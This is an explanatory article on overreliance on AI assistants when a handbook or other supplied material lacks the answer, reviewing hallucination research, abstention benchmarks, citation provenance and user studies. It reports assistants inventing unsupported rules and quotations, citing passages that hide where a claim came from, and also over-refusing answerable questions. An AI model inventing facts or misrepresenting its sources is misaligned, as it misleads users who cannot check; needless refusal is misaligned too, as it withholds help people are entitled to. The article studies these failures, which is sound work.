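# Overreliance on AI assistants for information the supplied material does not contain, and how to measure appropriate reliance

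## What it means to rely on an assistant beyond the material at hand

Overreliance on an AI assistant means relying on its output when this is not warranted, most often by accepting a wrong answer. The problem takes a particular form when people use an assistant to work with a fixed body of material, such as a contract, a staff handbook or a set of research papers. The language models behind current assistants learn from very large collections of text before they receive any document, so they can answer questions that the document leaves open. Some of those answers are right and useful, and some are made up.

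Suppose an employee who is expecting a child gives an assistant her company's benefits handbook and asks whether she can take her parental leave in two parts. The handbook grants twelve weeks of leave with thirty days' notice, but it doesn't mention splitting the leave. The assistant replies, in what reads like a rule copied from the handbook, that employees may split parental leave into two blocks, as long as each block lasts at least two weeks and both fall within a year of the birth.

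The case is invented but ordinary. *Employees use AI for benefits guidance but don't trust it yet* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that 24% of the 3,096 full-time US employees surveyed by the insurer Prudential used AI for guidance on their benefits. *Workers Are Using AI for Benefits* (2026), from the human-resources association SHRM, quotes the chief executive of a benefits-software company as saying that often 30% to 40% of employees' benefits questions arrive outside working hours. A growing number of employers now build their own assistants to answer these questions.

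### Four kinds of answer

Whether the handbook (the supplied material) supports the assistant's answer is a separate question from whether the answer is true of the employee's company. An answer that the material supports is a grounded answer, and one that it does not support is an unsupported answer. Either may be true or false.

| Kind of answer | Example | What a search of the handbook turns up |
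|---|---|---|
| Grounded and true | "Leave lasts twelve weeks." The handbook grants twelve weeks and so does the company. | A supporting passage |
| Grounded but false | "You must give thirty days' notice." The company moved to sixty days last spring and nobody updated the handbook. | A supporting passage |
| Unsupported but true | "You may split your leave." The HR office applies this rule but never wrote it into the handbook. | Nothing |
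| Unsupported and false | "You may split your leave." The HR office insists on one continuous block. | Nothing |

An unsupported answer can also contradict the material. If the assistant had said sixteen weeks of leave, checking the handbook would have revealed the mistake. Mistakes are harder to catch when the material neither supports nor contradicts the answer.

Much of the technical literature calls these cases hallucinations, but the meaning of that word has changed. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) recounts that the term first meant output with no basis in the input text and later also included fluent statements that are factually wrong, judged against some often implicit idea of world knowledge. The split-leave reply is a hallucination in the older sense whether or not the HR office has such a rule, but in the newer sense only if it has none.

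The confusion affects measurement. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) had a human annotator judge the factual correctness of 900 answers that three language models gave to general-knowledge questions, then compared those judgements with automatic labels. When labelling methods that looked for support in a short reference answer made mistakes, they tended to mark correct answers as hallucinated because the answers added true details that the reference lacked. When the researchers told AI judges to look for factual errors instead of missing support, agreement with the human improved for most combinations of judge and answering model. The researchers limit their criticism to general-knowledge tests and accept that support by the document is often the right thing to measure when a task is built on one.

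In one study of machine-written news summaries, about half of the details missing from the source articles were true. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) checked 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 summaries. The articles supported 1,921 of these. Another 441 were missing from the article but true, 421 were missing and false, and 55 misrepresented something the article did contain. One article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", for example, and the summary correctly introduced him as European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The annotators counted an item as false when they could find no evidence about it online, so the real share of true ones may be a little higher. The summarising model is now very old, so the ratio is not a reliable estimate for current assistants.

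Readers often welcome additions that are true. *FaithBench* (2024), a test set for summaries, has a separate category of "benign" hallucinations for content that the passage lacks but that world knowledge, common sense or logic supports. Researchers disagree about whether a summary should contain such content. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) described the disagreement and accepted additions that are factual and improve the summary.

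### Why the employee cannot tell true from false

Relying on an answer that the supplied material does not support can be sensible. Suppose the handbook says that pension contributions "vest after three years" but never explains the word. The assistant's explanation of vesting comes from learned knowledge, meaning what a model can state from its training without reading it in the supplied material. The employee would still be wrong to ignore the explanation, because vesting is a standard term that many public texts explain.

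The split-leave rule, by contrast, describes one company's practice, so a model could have learned it only if somebody had published it. The assistant may still guess the rule correctly, since companies copy one another's policies and the law limits their options. But a rule that is plausible for companies in general is weak evidence of what this company does.

Now suppose the employee has only the handbook and the reply to go on. She searches the handbook for anything about splitting leave and finds nothing. She would have found nothing whether the rule was real or the assistant had made it up, so she can't tell the two cases apart and has to treat them alike. She can accept all such answers, including the false ones, or reject them all and lose the true ones.

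Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, illustrate the same predicament with a maze. An AI reports that a path leads from the entrance to the exit. If it answers only yes or no, a person has to solve the maze to check the answer, or else trust it blindly or disregard it. If it draws the path, the person can check it quickly. For a simple factual question, a quoted passage from a trusted source serves the same purpose as the drawn path, which is why grounded answers are comparatively easy to check. The handbook has no passage to quote for the split-leave rule. That absence does not prove that the rule is false, just as a drawn path that runs through a wall does not prove that the maze has no solution.

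A model can state an invented rule as fluently as a real one, so the wording of a reply is little help in telling them apart. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, 2024), a review of about fifty papers, reports that users often take the fluency, length and speed of an output as signs of its accuracy.

The model may contain some trace of the difference. Cao and colleagues measured the probability that language models assigned to each item with and without access to the article. A simple classifier that used these two probabilities, along with whether the item appeared in the article, sorted true items from false ones correctly about 91% of the time. The employee doesn't see these probabilities. To find out whether the rule is real, she needs verification, which means checking it against a source outside the handbook, such as the HR office or a policy that the office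 has published elsewhere.

### Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour

Research on these questions began with autopilots and industrial control systems, long before language models. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used "misuse" to mean overreliance on automation, which can lead people to monitor a machine poorly or make biased decisions. They used "disuse" to mean neglecting or underusing automation, which they commonly traced to false alarms. Later writers mostly call this underreliance, which means rejecting or ignoring a system when relying on it was warranted. An employee who dismisses the explanation of vesting because the handbook does not contain it underrelies on her assistant.

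Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, argued that trust is a large part of why people make either error. They define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Here, it means that the assistant's output shapes what the user answers, writes or does. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine influence trust, trust influences the intention to rely on it, and people act on that intention only if circumstances permit.

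Because of those steps, trust and reliance do not always go together. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but do not have enough time to engage it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* that a person with little trust in a system may still have to rely on it. For example, the employee with a leave form due at midnight and the HR office closed may suspect that the assistant makes things up, but still follow its answer and enter two blocks of leave.

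Prudential's survey is consistent with this picture, though it does not prove it. One in four employees distrusted AI and about as many used it for benefits guidance, but Human Resources Director does not report how much the two groups overlap.

Lee and See use "calibration" to mean the match between a person's trust and what the system can do, which they treat as the goal. Overtrust exceeds the system's capabilities and can lead to misuse, while distrust falls short of them and can lead to disuse. They also describe functional specificity, the degree to which a person's trust tracks the system's separate functions instead of the system as a whole. This matters in the handbook case because an assistant may be excellent at finding and explaining what a handbook contains but poor at guessing what it leaves out. Suppose the employee has asked ten questions that the handbook settles and received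 ten good answers. She has good reason to trust the assistant on questions of that kind. If she extends that trust to an eleventh question that the handbook does not settle, she is relying on a function she has never tested, and she may see nothing on the screen that indicates the change.

### What language models change

Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, apply the older vocabulary to language models. They define overreliance as relying on a model beyond its warranted capabilities, by accepting incorrect output or inappropriately delegating a decision. They treat it as a behavior, usually unintentional, rather than a feeling.

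They group the causes under the model, the system around it and the user. Models produce human-like text, tend to agree with the user and sound confident. The surrounding system may or may not display uncertainty, offer explanations or slow the user down before an important step. Users have limited time and attention, and some are prone to automation bias, a tendency to defer to machines. These factors affect a user's estimates of how likely the model is to be right, how likely the user is to be right alone, and how much is at stake. A gap in the material strongly affects the second estimate. The handbook gave the employee no basis for a view of her own about split leave, so almost any confident reply will seem better than what she has.

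Earlier experiments on AI advice mostly used systems that gave a person one recommendation to accept or reject. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this setup is a poor fit for language models. People talk with a model over many turns, and it can influence them through how it frames a problem as well as through its final answer. An answer can also be partly right. The reply about parental leave contains three claims: that employees may split the leave, that each block must last two weeks, and that both must fall within a year. The HR office might confirm the first and have never heard of the other two. An employee who plans two ten-day blocks after reading the reply has relied on one part of it and ignored another, which a simple count of accepted and rejected answers cannot record. People also use the same model for tasks with quite different standards of success, and some of these tasks have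 no correct answer.

Better models may not solve the problem. Ibrahim and colleagues expect errors to become harder to spot as outputs grow more convincing. They argue this rather than measure it, but the argument has some force here because greater general ability does not give a model access to a company's unpublished rule. A better model might be more likely to reply that the handbook does not cover the question, which is a form of abstention, or it might fabricate a more believable rule.

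### Two readings of "appropriate"

Everyone agrees that people should rely on an assistant when this is warranted and not otherwise. The dispute is over what warrants it.

On the more common reading, reliance is appropriate if the accepted answer was correct. Accepting a wrong answer is overreliance, and rejecting a right one is underreliance. Fok and Weld call this outcome-graded reliance and object that nobody can apply it until the result is known. They ask whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment happened to fail. They also imagine two identical loan applications that receive the same AI prediction. One borrower repays and the other defaults. On the outcome-graded reading, relying on the AI was appropriate in one case and inappropriate in the other, although no one could have told the two applications apart.

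On the rival reading, reliance is appropriate if accepting the answer was reasonable given what the user could know at the time. In Fok and Weld's version, strategy-graded reliance, people should defer to the AI when they can expect it to do better than they would. In their example, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, deferring is sensible, even on the rare occasion when the AI turns out to be wrong. Later work formalizes this idea, using as its benchmark a rational decision-maker with the same information as the user.

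This reading has its own weakness, because it depends on where the expectation comes from. For example, a 2024 American Bar Association opinion allows lawyers to check an AI tool's output less thoroughly when earlier testing gives them a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". Williams (2026), in *From Process to Evidence*, examined the rules and guidance for New York's courts and found that they assume there is evidence about legal AI's error rates, when there is none. Lawyers without such evidence cannot say whether their reliance is reasonable. Fok and Weld similarly concede that people who misjudge how accurate they are relative to the AI may do worse by following the strategy.

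The two readings lead to opposite conclusions in a Canadian dispute. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot suggested that Moffatt could apply for the reduced fare retroactively, which the airline did not allow. By the outcome reading, Moffatt overrelied. The tribunal took the other view and ordered the airline to pay compensation. It found that relying on the chatbot was "reasonable in the circumstances" (quoted in CTV News, *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information*), because a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not.

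The material in that dispute did contain the answer. According to *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice*, the chatbot's reply linked to a page that contradicted it, so a customer who followed the link could have caught the error. The employee with the handbook has no such page to check. Under the outcome reading, her reliance is appropriate if the HR office allows split leave and overreliance if it does not, even though in both cases she believed a reply she had no means of confirming.

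On the reasonableness reading, the verdict on her reliance is the same whether the rule was true or false, and depends on where the statement came from. She could not have known whether the rule was true, but a few minutes' search would have shown her that it did not come from the handbook.

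## How assistants come to answer from outside the material

The employee's question about splitting her leave goes through several steps. Software selects text from the handbook, and the model reads that text with the question and writes an answer, often with citations. Content from outside the handbook can enter at each step, for different reasons.

### Finding the passages

If the material is short enough, the software can put all of it into the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers. Otherwise it cuts the documents into passages, searches for those that best match the question, and gives the model only these. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The search usually combines shared keywords with a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, so it finds passages on the same topic as the question but does not check whether they answer it.

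The search can also miss a passage that would have helped. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) split 2,642 pages of a wiki about the video game Minecraft into 11,612 passages and gave language models five passages per question. For the 700 questions that the wiki could answer, the five included the passage the question was based on 91% of the time. In the other 9% of cases, the wiki contained the answer, but the model may not have received it.

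When a search doesn't return the answer, a model can't tell whether the search failed or the handbook lacks the information. If it replies that the handbook doesn't cover split leave, the rule may still be on a page that the search missed. A cautious model may also decline questions it could have answered correctly. According to *MuninAI* (2026), which describes an assistant for research groups, some models declined to answer when the search failed to return the relevant document. Without any documents, the same models attempted those questions from learned knowledge and got some of them right.

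### Whether the text settles the question

An assistant may answer wrongly because it misread passages that contain the answer or because the passages do not contain it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposes separating these causes by checking whether the supplied text is sufficient, meaning that it supports a plausible and definite answer to the question. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient.

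The definition does not require the answer to be true. The employee's handbook is sufficient for a question about notice, even though its thirty-day figure is out of date, but not for her question about splitting the leave.

Joren and colleagues used a language model to sort questions from three public test sets by this definition, after checking that its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. When the text was insufficient, models of that time, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining.

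The models also correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient text. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions. In other cases, the text contained part of the answer and the model filled in the rest. For example, one question was which role the star of the film *Claudine's Return* had played in the sitcom *Married... with Children*. The text listed actresses but not their roles in the sitcom, so the roles had to come from the model's training. Requiring models to abstain whenever the text is insufficient would have prevented these correct answers. However, the test sets cover public facts rather than the unpublished practice of one company.

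Joren and colleagues also report that models abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell from 100% to 18.6%. The researchers suggest that any context at all may make a model more confident. But the comparison is hard to interpret because the totals appear to include questions that the documents did answer, and a model should abstain less on those.

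DeclineCraft tests only questions that a model should decline. Thakur and colleagues wrote 300 questions about things added to Minecraft after a cut-off date, then tested models without documents and with five passages retrieved from older wiki pages. On average, models acknowledged that they lacked the answer 17.1% of the time without documents and 56.4% of the time with the passages. Related but insufficient text therefore made these models more cautious, the opposite of what Joren and colleagues suggest.

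More searching reversed part of the gain. When Thakur and colleagues let models request up to two more rounds of retrieval, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B first abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched further, found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. The experiment can't show whether the extra text or the repeated prompting caused the overall decline in abstention.

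The same benchmark shows that a model can fail without inventing an answer. One question asked how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The correct answer is four, but the older pages listed only other materials. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text did not contain the answer. Llama 3.3 70B, working without documents, made up a value of eight. Qwen3 32B answered that the item did not exist and therefore provided zero points. Thakur and colleagues call this last response premise denial and do not count it as abstention, because missing information about an item is not evidence that the item is missing from the game. An assistant could similarly tell the employee, "Your company does not allow split leave." That reply sounds more cautious than permission to split the leave, but it has no more support in the handbook.

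### When the text and learned knowledge disagree

A document can also contradict what a model learned in training. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, reports that when experiments in 2021 replaced names in passages, models tended to keep their learned answers. The paper adds that later work attributed this to crude replacements, and found that advanced models readily follow a contradictory text if it is coherent and convincing.

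Setiawan tested whether an instruction to abstain protects against false text. The test used three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each question was tested with several sets of five passages. In one set, the passages were on the topic but lacked the answer. In another, one passage supported a wrong answer. For instance, a passage that identified the singer of a song as Tami Lynn was changed to name Anne Archer, and the other four passages did not contain the answer.

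The models had instructions to abstain if the passages did not contain enough information. They answered at most 1% of the time when the answer was missing. When one passage was false, they answered 41.6% of the time on average, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. Asking them to reason about whether the text was sufficient lowered the answer rate only to 37.8%. In a sense they followed the instructions, since the false passage contained enough information to answer.

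In a stricter check, each model answered the same question again without any passages and had to abstain if its two answers conflicted. This cut the rate to 13.3%, but the models also refused about half of the questions they had previously answered correctly from good passages. The check depends on a model having relevant knowledge from training, so it would not help with the handbook's outdated notice period, because a model is unlikely to know the company's new one. Setiawan did not test the largest models.

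### Telling the assistant to stay within the material

Setiawan's prompts all told the models to use only the passages, but many assistants receive no such instruction. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, tested what difference the instruction makes, using short reference texts that covered only some parts of a three-part question. For example, a prospective student might ask about tuition fees, living costs and the right to work part-time when the text covers only the first two. Some texts also invited a false inference. One stated that visa holders pay a health surcharge and that their families have the same entitlement to care, but did not explain what the surcharge buys. A reader could wrongly conclude that healthcare is then free for everyone.

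When the prompt only introduced the text as reference material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the text did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so on 90%. When Mohammadi added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out any part it did not cover, the rates fell to 0% and 6%. Llama also began to withhold answers on 7% of the parts the text did cover.

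This was a pilot with 30 cases and two fairly small models, but the size of the change suggests that much gap-filling happens by default, not because the models can't notice gaps. The default may suit many users. A student who wants a rough idea of living costs could well prefer an estimate to no answer, as long as she knows it is an estimate.

Even with the instruction, the models sometimes overstated the material. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the required score is 6.5. Estimates of how often this happened depend heavily on the judge. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge, 2% of Haiku's own answers to covered parts and 8% of Llama's contained an added claim. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers, the figures were 17% and 19%. Mohammadi's hand labels also differed from the judges' labels mostly on such cases.

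### Larger and newer models

More capable models have not reliably been better at abstaining when the material lacks an answer. Across the 27 models in DeclineCraft, larger ones answered more questions correctly, but neither size nor release date was significantly related to abstention. Answering from documents and abstaining appear to be partly separate skills. In *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026), DeepSeek-V3 scored 88.3% on questions that required finding and reading the right document in a long collection, but it invented details in 30.4% of its answers about people or things absent from the collection.

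Some models make the opposite mistake and refuse questions they could answer. *RefusalBench* (2025) reports that GPT-4o rarely answered when it should have refused, but wrongly refused more than 60% of the answerable questions in one of the benchmark's tests. Claude Sonnet 4 had the best refusal accuracy on that test, 73.0%, but only 36.1% on tasks with several documents. The kind of gap in the material also matters. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), most models abstained when a passage was incomplete but often gave unsupported answers to ambiguous questions that general knowledge could answer.

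The evidence on the most advanced models of autumn 2026 is less direct. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models, including Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, on multiple-choice questions about Arctic science with an option to abstain. Replacing the correct option with a wrong one made every model abstain more often, but by 11.1 percentage points at most. The differences between models were far larger. With the correct option present, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol abstained on 0.2% of questions and ChatGPT Astra on 63.0%. The results show how differently current models treat uncertainty, but they don't show how often the models would invent information missing from a document, such as a leave policy, because the questions were not about a document.

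Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to hallucinate inputs, for example by inventing the contents of a file that the user forgot to attach. On factual questions without documents, however, it abstains less often than the earlier Mythos 5 and gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. The newer model might therefore be safer for an employee who forgot to attach the handbook, but it is less clear that it would be safer if she attached a handbook that lacks the rule she asks about.

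### Unsupported statements in longer answers

Most of these tests use questions with short answers. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, studied longer replies that a journalist might request. They collected 300 documents about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, about half of them news articles and most of the rest legal documents. Their five queries ranged from a broad request for the main arguments to detailed questions about particular court cases. They ran each query with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except in ChatGPT, which accepted no more than 100.

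The tests covered Gemini 2.5 Pro and Google's document assistant NotebookLM in July 2025, and ChatGPT with GPT-5 in August 2025. Twelve of the 40 outputs, or 30%, contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40% each for ChatGPT and Gemini, and 13% for NotebookLM.

The tools seldom invented people or numbers, although several outputs contained made-up quotations. More often, they added descriptions that the documents did not support, such as a claim that an article was "written for a general audience". They also dropped attributions, so a senator's opinion at a hearing became a statement of fact about the dangers of TikTok. Like the strengthened claims in Mohammadi's pilot, these errors appear beside accurate material on the same subject, and a reader who checks only the names and dates would miss them.

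Hagar and colleagues attribute NotebookLM's lower rate to its explicit citations. That is plausible, but the study cannot establish it. The tools use different models and handle documents differently, and NotebookLM's rate is based on only 15 outputs, two of which were faulty. ChatGPT also used retrieval, so retrieval alone does not explain the difference. One of the researchers labelled all the outputs, and the models are now more than a year old.

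### What a citation shows

An assistant can state a fact learned in training and then cite a passage that happens to agree, which researchers call post-rationalisation. The cited passage does support the statement, but the citation is misleading about provenance (where the statement came from), because it also seems to show that the assistant got the statement from that passage.

If the cited passage supports the statement, a reader who opens it has good evidence for the statement, whether or not the assistant used the passage. But the citation can mislead her about where the assistant gets its answers. Suppose an employee asks how much leave the law guarantees. The assistant answers from learned knowledge and cites the handbook, which happens to give the correct figure. She checks the page, finds the figure and concludes that the assistant works from the handbook. This makes her more likely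 to believe its next answer, which is about something the handbook doesn't cover.

### Changing a date and asking again

When the passage and the model's learned knowledge agree, the answer alone doesn't show which one the model used. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) made the two disagree. They asked a model a question and looked for a number, usually a year, that appeared in both its answer and the retrieved passages. They replaced that number with a false one throughout the passages, then asked again. The model had used the passages if it reported the false number, and its learned knowledge if it repeated the original.

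For a question about when the Seljuk Empire began and ended, the researchers changed the founding year from 1037 to 1866 in every passage. The model Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037, and cited two of the passages that now gave 1866. When the passages placed the first iPhone in 1967, the same model replied that Apple released it on June 29, 1967. That answer is historically wrong, but it shows that the model took the year from the text.

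The researchers discarded cases where the model gave neither number or the question contained the original number. Sometimes a model gave both numbers. When an answer reported the planted number but added that the source looked wrong, they counted the claim as coming from the passages. The largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, gave this kind of answer in about a quarter of its cases. This is arguably the best response for a user because it reveals the conflict.

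| Model | Claims that came from learned knowledge | Share of those with a citation | Share of passage-based claims with a citation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1.2% | 17% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.5% | 44% | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.3% | 95% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.2% | 100% | 96% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 13.3% | 89% | 93% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7% | 94% | 98% |

The two smallest models often did not use the citation format at all. The other four attached citations to claims from learned knowledge about as often as to claims from the passages, so a citation was almost no help in identifying where a claim came from.

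These percentages depend on how far the researchers moved the date, which was 18 to 40 years in the table. With shifts of two to five years, the rate fell to 4.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 8.5% for Qwen2.5-14B. With shifts of 120 to 200 years, it rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. Rejecting an impossible date may be good judgement, and the model might have used the passage if it had been accurate. Abbas and colleagues accept that their test partly measures resistance to contradictory evidence, and regard the smallest shifts as the closest approximation to provenance.

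### Why checking for support does not reveal provenance

Developers often check citations with a second model that estimates whether a passage supports a claim. Abbas and colleagues tested whether such checkers could distinguish claims that came from learned knowledge from claims that came from the supplied material. Given one of each, a useful checker should rate the claim from learned knowledge as less supported. Across four checkers and six answering models, this happened about 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

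The researchers argue that this follows logically, because a model that answers from learned knowledge picks a citation that agrees with its answer, so the answer passes a support check. This is convincing for ordinary use, where the passage usually does agree, but it does not fully explain their results, because they had removed the original date from every passage. For Qwen2.5-7B, none of the 35 claims from learned knowledge cited a passage that contained the claimed number. A reliable checker should have detected the contradiction, yet the one they examined gave these claims a higher average support score than the others. The experiment therefore also revealed a simpler weakness in the checker, which did not detect a changed date in a passage on the right subject.

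Comparing the probability that a model assigns to the disputed number with and without the passages worked better, much as it did for Cao and colleagues' news summaries. The best versions of this method ranked about 79% of pairs correctly. But claims from learned knowledge were rare, so even these versions mostly flagged claims that had come from the passages. The comparison also shows whether a model had learned a number, which is different from whether it used that knowledge in its answer. Without the passages, Qwen2.5-7B could produce the right number for 220 of the claims, but its answers matched the altered passages for 191 of them.

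These measurements are sensitive to small errors in the test passages. The first version of the experiment changed the numbers in the body of each passage but not in its title. A passage headed "2016 Summer Olympics" could give the year as 2029 in its text, so a model that read 2016 from the title appeared to be answering from learned knowledge. Correcting this error lowered the measured rate of answers from learned knowledge from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B.

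The corrected figures still come from open models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The rate rose with size among the Qwen models, but nobody has shown that the trend continues in larger models. The test also works only for claims that contain a number to replace, usually a date. It gave no clear result in 19% to 24% of cases.

It cannot be applied directly to the split-leave rule either, because the handbook contains no such rule to alter. The 1.2% to 15.7% range is how often models bypassed an answer in the material they were given, not how often they cite a document for something it never mentions. The employee can detect that second kind of error without an experiment if she opens the cited page and looks for the rule.

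## What people do when the material has no answer

Few experiments show whether people in the employee's position would open the handbook and look for the missing rule. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews eighteen studies of how people use AI answers while doing a task. Only one includes a question that the supplied material cannot answer, although in another, by Ashktorab and colleagues, an assistant introduces invented content into a writing task based on a document.

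### A question the survey could not answer

In the first of these experiments, Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (*You Always Get an Answer*, 2025) used a program that turns survey data into personas, fictional characters who stand for groups of respondents. Their two personas, Linda and Mark, came from a survey of about 10,000 Americans on attitudes to AI. The 54 participants, most of them researchers or engineers, had to find out seven things about a persona by chatting with it. The survey had no data on one of these, the persona's view of using generative AI to write on social media, so the correct choice was "No answer" from a list that also offered "Favor", "Oppose", "Not sure" and "Refuse".

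The program gave a plausible but unsupported answer to 28 of the 54 participants (52%), and 16 of those 28 then answered wrongly. This is the paper's figure of 57%, which is equivalent to about 30% of all participants. Of the 26 participants who did not receive an unsupported answer, only one answered wrongly.

Many of the invented answers reused survey results on related subjects. One reply cited a result that 72% of the persona's group wanted social media companies to favour accurate decisions over quick ones when looking for false information. That figure makes the reply look well supported, but it has nothing to do with writing posts.

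Half of the 28 invented answers also included a statement that the survey had no data on the question. Readers can use the published counts to work out how people did with each kind of reply.

| Reply from the persona | Participants | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Admission that the data are missing, with no invented answer | 25 | 1 (4%) |
| Invented answer together with an admission | 14 | 5 (36%) |
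| Invented answer without an admission | 14 | 11 (79%) |
| Neither | 1 | 0 |

Admitting that the material has no answer seems to help, but much less when the program also gives a plausible answer. The groups are small, though, and Kaate and colleagues did not assign the replies at random. The way a participant phrased the question, for example, might have affected both whether the program made the admission and how the participant answered.

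The true acceptance rate could also be lower or higher than 57% because of the scoring and the answer options. One participant remarked that the persona "has no specific information so I'm not sure". Anyone who chose "Not sure" for that reason had noticed the gap but still counted as wrong. But the "No answer" option may have reminded people that data could be missing, and the employee with the handbook gets no such reminder. The 57% figure also comes from only one question put to one program.

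### Film trivia and "I don't know"

Unlike the study by Kaate and colleagues, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) included a comparison group that worked without AI. In five online experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They typed their answers and could leave a question blank or write "I don't know", which the researchers call suspending judgment.

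Some participants could also consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all of these details wrong. In the first experiment they queried it live, but about 10% of requests failed, so the researchers then switched to showing one of three stored replies that the model had given to each question. For example, when asked which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, the model answered a boar, a crocodile and a wolf at different times. The answer key lists a sea monster or a griffin.

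| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | Suspended judgment: no AI | Suspended judgment: AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (live AI) | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b (stored replies) | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 (AI shown unasked) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
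| 4 (AI shown unasked) | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The answers that were neither correct nor suspended were wrong. In Experiment 3, unpaid participants without AI gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions, and those with AI to about 88%. Most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer. But the share of correct answers also fell, from 28% to 11%, so some people must have given up an answer that they knew or could have guessed. We can't tell who they were, because nobody answered first without the AI and then again with it, as participants do in some studies of reliance.

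Some correct answers may also have come from copying. One of the stored replies about the turtle in the animated film *Momo* was "green", which the answer key accepts. Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 6% on average from that reply alone, not far below the 7% to 11% scored by unpaid participants with AI.

Participants with AI were also much more confident in their answers. In Experiment 2, the only one that measured this, unpaid participants rated their confidence at an average of 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it.

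### Payment for accuracy

People might take more care when mistakes cost them money. From Experiment 2 on, half the participants earned ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

Payment made people somewhat warier of the AI. In Experiment 3, where every question came with a reminder of the payment, paid participants consulted the AI on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, while unpaid participants consulted it on 5.3. Paid participants also declined more often and gave more correct answers. But those with AI still declined only 8% of the questions, while paid participants without it declined 41%.

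Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that AI would weaken the effect of payment on people's willingness to decline to answer. They found no such weakening in any of the three experiments that tested for it. Payment raised the rate of declining by a few percentage points in most comparisons, with or without AI, and access to AI lowered it by far more.

Under this payment rule, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. The averages from Experiment 3 imply that paid participants lost about 36 cents over six questions with AI and about 3 cents without it. But in Experiment 2, paid participants with AI put their confidence at 73.5 out of 100, and answering made sense for someone that confident. The payments gave people a reason to be careful but did not help them identify which answers were wrong.

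In the first four experiments, people chose whether to consult the AI. In the fifth (Experiment 4), its reply appeared automatically beside every question, much as search engines now place AI summaries above their results. Suspension was just as rare, at 1% among unpaid participants and 7% among paid ones, so people don't have to seek advice to be swayed by it.

### What wrong-by-design advice can show

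Following an assistant that is usually right makes sense, and people who do so may say "I don't know" less often only because they are better informed. Marcoccia and colleagues ruled out this explanation by choosing questions the AI would get wrong. Their participants answered more questions without knowing more, so the experiments isolate deference, the tendency to accept an answer because it is offered.

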